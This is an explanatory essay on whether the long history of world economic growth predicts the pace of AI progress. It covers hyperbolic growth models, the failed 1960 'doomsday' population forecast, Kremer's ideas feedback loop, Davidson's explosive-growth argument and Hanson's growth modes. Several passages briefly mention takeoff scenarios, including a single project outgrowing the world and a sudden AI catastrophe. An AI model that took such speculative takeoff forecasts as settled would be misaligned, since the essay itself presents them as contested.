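# The history of economic growth as a guide to the pace of AI progress

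## What is being compared, and how growth is measured

The world economy has grown faster and faster over the past twelve thousand years. Its early doublings took millennia, and the most recent one took about two decades. Some forecasters think this record is the best guide to what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do, because growth has always depended on new ideas and AI may come to supply them too. Others expect a sudden burst with no precedent in economic history, or no change of pace at all. The question also matters for safety planning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the economics of growth to argue that AI progress could speed up sharply.

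Three terms are standard in this debate. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. An intelligence explosion, a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is a rapid rise in capability once machines can design better machines. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers apply "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover nearly every tool people have made, while others apply it only to a technology that has fully automated the process. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in a finite time, a much stricter condition than Good's.

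Views differ on whether a takeoff would continue the long acceleration of economic growth or break with it. Proponents of continuous acceleration expect the growth rate to keep rising with the size of the economy, with AI replacing population growth as a driver. The economist Robin Hanson expects a new growth mode, another long era of roughly constant growth, which would be much faster than industrial growth, just as industrial growth was much faster than growth under farming. A local explosion would be an intelligence explosion within one project, fast enough for that project to outgrow the rest of the world. Proponents of steady growth see AI as another technology that will keep growth at its modern pace without raising it, as earlier technologies have.

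These answers imply very different numbers. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes the conventional expectation as world growth of 2.5% a year or less by the end of this century. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives two other views. Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay *Situational Awareness*, thinks 30% a year is possible by the end of the decade. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to hold at 5% a year until, without warning, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Ordinary growth today is therefore weak evidence about which answer is right, because we would see it under steady growth, in the years before a local explosion, or before a new growth mode had become large enough to notice.

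### Growth rate, doubling time and gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage it rises each year, and its doubling time is how long it would take to double at that rate. For a growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which for small rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage. The International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At that rate, the world economy would double in about 23 years.

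Doubling times are easier to use than percentages over long spans, because ancient growth rates are tiny fractions of a percent. Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains his gross world product (GWP) series in plain language in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In 1990 dollars, the series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, a factor of 46,000, or about fifteen and a half doublings. If the doublings had been evenly spaced, each would have taken 776 years, but the last one, from 2000 to 2019, took 19 years.

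| Growth per year | Doubling time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 776 years | Average of Roodman's series, 10,000 BCE to 2019 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | Upper end of the conventional long-run expectation |
| 3.1% | 23 years | IMF forecast for 2026 |
| 3.7% | 19 years | Average of Roodman's series, 2000 to 2019 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Aschenbrenner's scenario |

Coefficient Giving's (formerly Open Philanthropy's) *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* observes that the growth rate has been roughly constant since 1900 but has risen enormously over the longer run. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which of the two trends forecasters should give more weight when extrapolating.

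AI ability has no unit as useful as the dollar, which makes its progress harder to compare with economic growth. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The Elo ratings of the best chess programs have risen at a roughly steady pace, which is linear progress on that scale. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so "AI is improving exponentially" means little without a stated scale.

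### Output before 1800

Nobody recorded world output in 10,000 BCE or in the Middle Ages, so economic historians infer it mostly from population. They can do this because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800.

The reasoning goes back to Thomas Malthus. Suppose a farming village finds a way to grow a fifth more wheat. People eat better, more of their children survive, and the population grows. Because land is scarce, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and wheat per person falls back towards its old level. Once it gets there, the population stops growing. In a Malthusian economy like this one, progress increases the number of people but hardly raises their incomes, so multiplying the population by a subsistence income gives a fair estimate of total output.

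Roodman calculates his starting value for gross world product (GWP), in 10,000 BCE, by multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Maddison's estimates of average income changed little for many centuries, from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. By 2019, with some 7.7 billion people alive, GWP per person was about $9,500. Output has grown 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, with population growing by a factor of about 1,900 and income per person by a factor of about 24. Most of the growth in income per person came after 1500.

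Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income moved with population, which blurs short-run events. Average income in Europe probably rose after the Black Death, because the survivors had more land each, but in Roodman's series income falls slightly over the century of the plague, from $551 to $541. A larger consequence is that the acceleration of output before 1800 is mostly an acceleration of population, so the output and population series do not confirm each other independently. Scholars have pieced together the population figures from old censuses and from guesses about how many people a given kind of farming could feed.

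### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate:

dy/dt = s·y

Here y is the quantity, such as GWP, dy/dt is the speed at which it rises, and s is the growth rate. The solution is y = y₀·e^(st), where y₀ is the starting value. Every doubling takes the same amount of time, and y is finite at every date. The growth rate doesn't depend on size, so two villages that each grow at 1% a year would still grow at 1% if they merged.

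In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that for human beings a merger should make a difference, because people copy one another's innovations. Roodman writes their more general equation as

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives a growth rate of s·y^B. The scale exponent B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B = 0, the equation reduces to the exponential one. If B = 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE is B = 0.55, which means each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46. A negative B would mean growth slows as the economy gets larger.

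When B is positive the growth is hyperbolic, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. The easiest way to see this is to follow y^(−B) instead of y. For B = 1 that is just 1/y, which shrinks as y grows. Differentiating y^(−B) and putting in the equation for dy/dt gives a rate of change of −sB, which is a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value, y₀^(−B), and a straight line that falls at a constant slope must hit zero. It does so at

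t_c = y₀^(−B) / (sB)

Converting back to y gives the full solution:

y = (y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

As t approaches t_c the bracket shrinks to nothing and y passes every bound. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity.

Doubling times show the same thing. Suppose B = 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The growth rate at each point in the second doubling is twice what it was at the matching point in the first, so the second takes 500 years, the third 250 and the fourth 125. The sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … never exceeds 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. After ten doublings, 1,998 years have passed, the quantity is 1,024 times its original size, and the eleventh doubling will take just under a year.

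With B = 0.55, each doubling takes 2^(−0.55), or about 0.68, times as long as the one before: 1,000 years, then 683, then 467, then 319. The infinite series adds up to 1,000 / (1 − 0.683), or roughly 3,150 years, about 3.2 times the length of the first doubling. Growth therefore still reaches infinity in a finite time, but it approaches more gradually. After ten doublings, about 70 years remain, and the eleventh doubling takes 22 of them.

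Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the hypothesis that until the twentieth century the growth rate was roughly proportional to output, which amounts to B = 1. Roodman replied in a comment that a less precise hypothesis would be more useful, because any B above zero leads to infinite output in finite time. He is right about the mathematics. If B were well below 1, the singularity would come later and growth would accelerate more gradually, but there would be no singularity only if B were zero or less.

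### What an infinity in the formula means

Von Foerster and his co-authors fitted their equation to two thousand years of population estimates and found that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. Population stopped following the curve decades before that date. Roodman notes that its growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. His own fit to GWP reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Neither date is a forecast that anything will become infinite. The growth economist Robert Solow distinguished between a quantity exceeding any bound eventually and its doing so by a particular date.

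Output cannot become infinite, so something the formula leaves out must take over before the date when it predicts infinity. Roodman suggests several candidates, including time lags and natural resources. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. A process that moves in steps of fixed length can produce enormous numbers but never an infinite one. When Roodman added exhaustible resources to a simulated economy, output shot up and then collapsed. Andrey Korotayev, who fits similar curves to the history of life and technology, interprets the date of the predicted infinity as an inflection point after which change slows down. A good hyperbolic fit to the past is compatible with all of these possibilities, so it does not show which comes next.

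Ord points out that growth can be super-exponential, meaning that its rate keeps rising, while size stays finite at every date. His simplest case is dy/dt = y·log(y), where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size. Doubling times then shrink roughly like 1,000 years, 500, 333, 250 and so on. They tend towards zero, as in the hyperbolic case, but so slowly that their sum has no limit and y never reaches infinity. The two sequences are hard to tell apart over the first few doublings, especially in noisy historical data, so shrinking doubling times are much weaker evidence of hyperbolic growth than of acceleration.

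Economists now apply the power-law equation to AI research, replacing GWP with AI capability or efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three cases: progress that fizzles out when the feedback is too weak, exponential progress on the knife-edge, and self-sustaining acceleration above it. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early version in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed doubles their working speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and chip speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. This is the B = 1 series again, with years in place of millennia. The formula would fail by the eleventh doubling, when the new chips would have to be designed and manufactured in seventeen hours.

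## Continuous acceleration driven by people and ideas

The power-law equation describes acceleration but doesn't explain why growth should depend on size. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. The loop speeds up because ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for anyone else. Ten million families can use the same design of plough, even though no two of them can plough the same strip of land at once, and the design takes no more effort to invent for ten million families than for ten. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and everyone can use each one.

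Roodman gives the example of an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, as adding a second copy of the economy would, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much output to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from two to six. Output then grows ninefold, to 36. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

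### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The date predicted by the best-known forecast from this kind of reasoning arrived in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the fact that most populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food until their numbers level off. The three, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought that people might differ because they communicate. People who can form coalitions act as one team against nature, and a bigger team may do better.

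They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, checked that the estimates were independent of one another, and fitted a curve:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a scale exponent B of about 1.01, so population is almost inversely proportional to the time left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. That is a small gap for two thousand years that include the Black Death, although the early estimates are much less certain than 7%.

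The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the population biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the exact day was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster and his coauthors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence available in his time, and Napoleon to within 30. The curve works less well when run backwards, reaching a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

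The forecast did well for three decades. The formula gives 4.0 billion people for mid-1980, when there were about 4.45 billion, and 5.1 billion for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. In the 1960s population grew by about 2% a year, faster than the formula's roughly 1.6%. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that, the curve rose much faster than population. For 2019 the formula gives about 25 billion people, more than three times the true figure of 7.7 billion. By 13 November 2026, as Gibbs reports, population had passed 8 billion. Even with the singularity moved to 2032, the late end of the margin of error, and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026.

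The formula failed because birth rates fell. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. World output kept rising over those decades, but families used it to live better instead of having more children. More output no longer led to more people, although more people still led to more ideas, and more ideas to more output.

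Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a control mechanism to hold population steady, which they thought would mean halving the birth rate to a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). The complexity scientist Luis Rocha, who discussed the forecast with von Foerster, remembers it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for limiting population before finite resources did. His larger lesson, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), is that past data will mislead when a system can regulate itself. The failed forecast is good evidence against extending a trend after its mechanism has changed, but much weaker evidence against the idea that the mechanism drove growth before 1960.

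### From subsistence farming to a hyperbola

Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that a larger population grows faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the same result from economics. He starts with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from its inputs:

Y = A · p^α · T^(1−α)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so he sets T to 1. Income per person is then y = A · p^(α−1). Since α − 1 is negative, more people on the same land means less income for each.

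The next step is Malthus's. If population adjusts quickly, income always stays at a subsistence level, ȳ, and solving for p gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If landowners receive a third of output, a share Kremer calls generous, then 1 − α is one-third and the exponent is 3. A 10% improvement in technology would then support 33% more people at the same income per person.

The last step concerns ideas. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, so twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. With g standing for research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate

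(dA/dt)/A = g · p

The formula for p makes population grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Putting the two together gives

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)] · p

This is the power-law equation with B = 1, so it has a finite-time singularity. If technology instead improved at a constant rate regardless of population, the model would give exponential growth.

Two of these assumptions need defending. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, Ashraf and Galor (2011) tested the subsistence assumption by comparing countries before industrialisation. They found that countries with more productive land and better technology had denser populations but were not noticeably richer, as Malthus's reasoning implies.

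The assumption about ideas is more doubtful, because the easiest discoveries may come first. Kremer allows for this with a more general equation proposed by the growth economist Charles Jones, dA/dt = g · p · A^φ. The original assumption is φ = 1. With φ = 0, each person adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage as technology advances. Population growth is then proportional to p^α, so B falls from 1 to about two-thirds. It stays positive because a small gain in technology supports a much larger gain in people. If land's share is one-third, the acceleration disappears only when φ falls to −2. At that value, doubling the level of technology would cut each person's yearly contribution to a quarter.

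Postwar growth is evidence against the idea that technology sped up by itself and population growth merely followed. Kremer calculates that this would require φ to be about 4, so that every doubling of technology made technology grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anywhere near eightfold.

### Tests on a million years of population

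If technology had improved independently of population, the size of the population would not predict how fast it was about to grow. Kremer tested this on 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990. In his simplest regression, each additional billion people is associated with 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The line passes almost exactly through zero growth at zero population, as the model requires, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When he estimated the exponent B from the data, he got values between 0.91 and 1.43, depending on the end date and how heavily he weighted long periods.

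The fit depends heavily on recent centuries, when population was large and growing fast. But the acceleration began well before industrialization. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. The last figure is lower than the 0.09% to 0.28% a year that the regression line, with its slope of 0.52, implies for a population of 170 to 545 million. Gaps like this are consistent with Garfinkel's argument that we cannot tell from the early data whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate jumps.

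Kremer's other test compares isolated regions instead of using a time series. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island. The people in each region began with similar tools and had almost no further contact for more than eleven thousand years. If larger populations have more ideas, the largest region should have ended up with the best technology and the densest population.

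| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which Kremer lists at about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. If land area were unrelated to technology, the chance of all five places ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

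That figure overstates the strength of the evidence. Large regions have advantages besides more inventors. Jared Diamond, whose work Kremer uses for Tasmania, later argued that the Old World pulled ahead largely because it had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The model's numerical predictions are also uneven. It predicts less than a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas, and matching the Old World requires a value of g/(1−α) about six times the slope in the simplest regression. Still, a theory in which technology advances at the same rate everywhere can't explain why the regions diverged at all. Kremer's model gets the direction right, and it correctly predicts that Tasmania and Australia would both stay thinly settled, at almost the same density, despite a hundredfold difference in size.

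### Why population stopped accelerating

The simple version of the model assumes that population catches up instantly with any advance in technology, but population growth has a ceiling because families can only have so many children. The model's rate of technological progress keeps rising with the number of people, so technology eventually improves faster than population can follow. Income per person then rises above subsistence for the first time.

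At low incomes, more food means more surviving children, but as incomes rise, parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more, so families choose to have fewer children. Demographers call this shift the demographic transition. Kremer adds it to his model and finds that, on every path, population and income rise together until income passes the level at which births begin to fall. Population growth then slows while income growth speeds up. So the ideas feedback loop should itself produce the slowdown in population growth that made the 1960 forecast fail, once the loop has run fast enough. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) presents a related model that also reproduces thousands of years of almost flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise.

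Output growth afterwards depends on φ. If φ = 1, a large population keeps technology growing quickly even if the population stops growing. If φ is below 1, technological growth slows down unless the population keeps growing. The value of φ hardly matters for explaining the distant past, because B is positive either way, but it matters a great deal for the coming century.

### Adding chance to the growth equation

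Roodman models output instead of population because he considers output a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. Output growth also slowed much less than population growth after the 1960s. His main technical change is to build random shocks into the growth process.

The Black Death shows why this matters. A plague lowers more than one point on the graph. It leaves fewer people to have ideas, so later output is lower too, and the gap widens because growth depends on size. Kremer's regressions give every period its own separate error, which misses this compounding. Ordinary regression also copes badly with uneven gaps between observations, and in the GWP series the first two are 5,000 years apart while the last two are nine. Roodman therefore borrows a method from finance, where analysts model share prices as a stream of tiny random movements:

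dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B)) dW

The term with s is the power-law growth described earlier. The term with δ allows for a steady gain or loss, such as the loss of knowledge that people forget. The last term adds the shocks, where dW is a random step and σ sets its size. Running the equation many times from the same starting point gives many alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one of them and still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others.

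Roodman hoped that the shocks would make infinity merely possible, but they made almost no difference. His estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date for the explosion is 2047, plus or minus 16 years. These probabilities account for bad luck and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

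The results hold up fairly well when he changes the data. Scaling the ancient figures up or down to reflect their uncertainty keeps the median between 2043 and 2050. Extending the series back to one million BCE moves it to 2041 with one observation per decade after 1950, or to 2060 with one per year. Using population instead of output moves the median much further, to 2175, because the equation has to fit the fall in births.

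For most of the past twelve thousand years, actual output lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This is the best statistical evidence for smooth acceleration, and on a suitably scaled graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from one long acceleration. But when Roodman fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and simulated forwards, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913, the next two observations, was also above the 90th percentile of the range predicted from all earlier data. Since 1990, output has consistently been in the lower part of the predicted range. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, so the acceleration was less smooth than the long-run fit suggests.

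### Checking the date of 2047

A short calculation shows how much of the 2047 date comes from recent growth. On a pure hyperbola with B = 0.55, without shocks, each doubling of output multiplies the time left before the singularity by 0.683. The latest doubling took the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. If T is the time that was left in 2000, then

T − 0.683·T = 19 years

so T is about 60 years. By 2019 some 41 years remained, which puts the singularity around 2060, thirteen years after the fitted median.

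The dates differ because Roodman estimates s and B from the whole series, so his equation gives a growth rate for each level of output, regardless of recent growth. On a pure hyperbola, the growth rate is 1/(B × time left). With 28 years left in 2019, growth would have been about 6.5% a year, but it had actually averaged 3.7% since 2000. Roodman's equation treats this shortfall as chance, so its predicted growth returns to the curve at once. The hand calculation assumes that the shortfall is real and that acceleration resumes from the lower rate.

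On a true hyperbola, the predicted date would stay the same no matter when anyone calculated it. Repeating the calculation with the 3.1% growth that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026 moves the singularity to around 2086, about 60 years away. One year's growth is a noisy guide, but a date that recedes this quickly suggests the world economy isn't currently following the curve.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable. In standard growth models, the economy settles into steady growth because the modeller assumes that technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model. When he lets output feed back into all the inputs, steady growth almost never occurs. The system either takes off or decays, and the starting point can determine which. He started capital, education and technology at 0.03117 in one simulation and 0.03107 in another.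 The first economy exploded around the year 1800, while the second never escaped poverty.

This kind of instability also makes collapse possible. Roodman mentions resource depletion, nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and an AI-caused disaster among the ways growth could end. When he fits his equation to data going back to one million BCE, it gives humanity's ancestors a 97.8% chance of never taking off, which would make our existence a matter of luck. He thinks the equation is more likely too simple for that span, partly because it uses the same constants before and after the evolution of language.

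Diminishing returns to research weaken the acceleration but don't obviously end it. A B of 0.55 implies that a given amount of investment has produced about as much new productivity at every stage of history. But Roodman estimates from American data for 1930 to 2015 that each doubling of productivity cut what a given investment achieved to about an eighth. Putting that figure into his formula lowers B to about 0.15, so each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by 11% instead of 46%. Growth would still accelerate, but too slowly for anyone to notice for decades. Even this slower acceleration assumes that more output still leads to more people, or to something that can do their work.

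### Machines in place of people

AI could be that substitute. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) says the singularity was cancelled when population growth slowed, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. Tom Davidson developed the argument most fully in his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. He defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and asks whether it could happen before 2100.

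His argument turns on what an economy can buy more of. Suppose the number of workers is fixed and capital earns a third of income, as it roughly does today. Doubling every machine and building then raises output by only 26%, because the same people have to operate twice as much equipment. Investment alone runs into diminishing returns. Now suppose that AI systems and robots can do every job that people do. Doubling capital doubles the workforce too, so output doubles as well:

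Y = A · K

K now includes the machine workers. If the economy invests a share s of its output, K grows at the rate s·A, ignoring wear and tear. An improvement in technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently, whereas before it raised output only once. If A improved at a constant pace, growth would keep accelerating but wouldn't become infinite in finite time. If machines also did the research, a larger K would make A grow faster, which would make K grow faster in turn. Machines would then take the place of children in the ideas feedback loop, and the equations would again have a finite-time singularity.

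The new feedback loop could also run much faster than the old one. A child takes about two decades to become a worker, and the human population never grew by much more than 2% a year. A factory can produce machine workers as fast as investment and materials allow, and a trained AI system can run on new hardware as soon as someone installs it. On a hyperbola with B = 0.55, growth passes Davidson's threshold of 30% a year about seven years before the singularity, so reaching it doesn't require near-infinite output.

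Davidson considers explosive growth this century plausible, but he doesn't trust extrapolations of Roodman's curve to predict when it would begin. The curve has overpredicted growth for decades, and the early data are poor. His main objection is that population growth drove the historical acceleration, and since the demographic transition, higher output no longer leads to more people. Anyone who extends the curve to 2047 has to assume that something else has already taken over the role of population growth.

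On this view, the history of growth supports the claim that if machines can replace human workers across nearly the whole economy, including research, growth should start to accelerate again. Even then, weak links (tasks that stay slow or that machines cannot do) could hold back total output. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research might also close years before the one that runs through the wider economy. The timing depends on when AI can do the work, which cannot be inferred from estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019.

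## A series of growth modes, each faster than the last

In the models of Kremer and Roodman, growth speeds up continuously because the economy keeps getting larger. Robin Hanson thinks instead that the growth rate has jumped only a few times, with long eras of steady growth in between. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits this idea to two million years of world output. Hanson calculates that if the next jump resembles the earlier ones, the world economy could end up doubling every couple of weeks, and the jump would probably come within a century. These figures are from his May 2000 revision, and a later one from October 2000 differs in places.

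### Fitting the modes to the data

Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world output, measured by the number of people that output could support at subsistence. Most are by the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated early output from population, much as Roodman later did. For the time before 10,000 BCE, De Long had relied on forty-year-old guesses from a single source. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE.

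The growth estimate for the whole hunting era therefore rests on a few numbers. Population grew fiftyfold between those two dates, which is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or about one every 220,000 years. The series doesn't show whether growth was steady in between. The genetic evidence that Hanson cites is consistent with steady exponential growth but doesn't establish it.

His simplest model adds several exponentials together. Their sum can jump to a faster growth rate even though each one grows at a constant rate. For example, a country might have an old sector that produces 1,000 units and doubles every century, and a new sector that produces one unit and doubles every ten years. After fifty years, the new sector is only about 2% of the total and has hardly any visible effect on total output. After 111 years, the two sectors are equal. Thirty years later, the new sector makes up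 almost nine-tenths of the economy, and the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's pace.

Hanson's sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. The doubling times are 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The first, second and fourth correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The 58-year term has no obvious counterpart in history, and Hanson suspects the model needs it only because industrial growth arrived more gradually than a plain sum of exponentials allows.

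He prefers a version that drops this term and adds a parameter for how gradually one mode replaces the next. It has the same number of free parameters and fits slightly better, with an average error of 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | 16 (of brain size) |
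| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The row for animal brains is a reference point, not a measure of output. Hanson includes it because an economy could not begin until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. Fossils suggest that the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years after animals became common.

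### Sharp and smooth transitions

The extra parameter comes from a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output that the old mode would produce, y is the output of the new one, and a sets how the two combine. If a = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If a is very large, C is almost exactly the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. If a is close to zero, the switch is very slow.

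Differentiating the formula shows that the growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. The ratio of the weights, (y/x)^a, grows at a rate equal to a times the difference between the two growth rates. A small value of a therefore slows the transition to the new mode, even when that mode is growing very fast.

For the change from hunting to farming, Hanson estimates the parameter a at 2.4. With that value, the weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doubling times. For the change from farming to industry, he estimates a at 0.094, and the same rise takes about 430 years, or 68 of industry's doubling times. The industrial transition therefore takes fewer years but is far more gradual relative to how fast the new economy grows.

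Hanson argues that farming replaced hunting because hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour. Farming and industry, by contrast, helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology often improved farms.

The slow handover also explains why the 6.3-year doubling time for industry is much shorter than the actual doubling time around 2000, which Hanson puts at about 15 years. In the fitted model, the industrial mode has a weight of about 45% in 2000 and only reaches equal weight with the old mode in 2020. This gives the whole economy a doubling time of roughly 14 years in 2000. On this account, the world was still halfway through the Industrial Revolution, and the economy hadn't yet reached its full industrial speed.

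Growth since 2000 is evidence against that claim. The model's fitted values imply that world growth should have risen from about 5.1% a year in 2000 to 5.9% in 2026, and eventually to 11.6%. Instead it averaged 3.7% up to 2019, and the forecast for 2026 is 3.1%. Part of the gap arises because De Long's series includes the value of new kinds of goods, which ordinary statistics largely miss. But the model predicts rising growth over a period when growth seems, if anything, to have slowed. The plain sum of exponentials, in which industry has a doubling time of 15 years and growth then levels off, has matched growth since 2000 better than the version Hanson prefers.

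If the "old" mode still made up half of the economy in 2020, it can't be farming in the literal sense, which was a tiny part of the economy by then. Hanson looks for something that already grew at the new speed before the rest of the economy did, and finds it in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers has doubled every 10 years. He tentatively suggests that the new mode is the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, and that the old one is the slower spread of seeds and tools from place to place.

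### Deriving the forecast

To forecast a fourth economic mode, Hanson has to assume that something about the past transitions will repeat. He assumes that each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, so the earlier ones are samples of what the next might be.

By Robin Hanson's count, the doubling time halved 7.3 times between brains and hunting, 7.9 times between hunting and farming, and 7.2 times between farming and industry. The doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Halving that 7.2 times gives 2.3 weeks, 7.3 times gives 2.1, and 7.9 times gives 1.3. An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

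The three results are close together, but they all come from one choice of model. The sum of four exponentials has a 58-year term that splits the industrial speed-up into two smaller ones. With that model, the same method gives doubling times of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement from June 1998, Hanson had given a similar range, from one month to four years, and expected the change within about fifty years.

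Estimating when the next mode will take over requires a second assumption, about how long a mode lasts. In the fitted model, farming was dominant from 4856 BCE to 2020, long enough for 7.6 doublings at farming's growth rate. If industry also lasts for 7.6 doublings, at 6.3 years each, the next mode would take over in about 2067. The date would be 2075 if industry lasts for 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, and 2120 if it lasts for 16, as the growth of brain size did.

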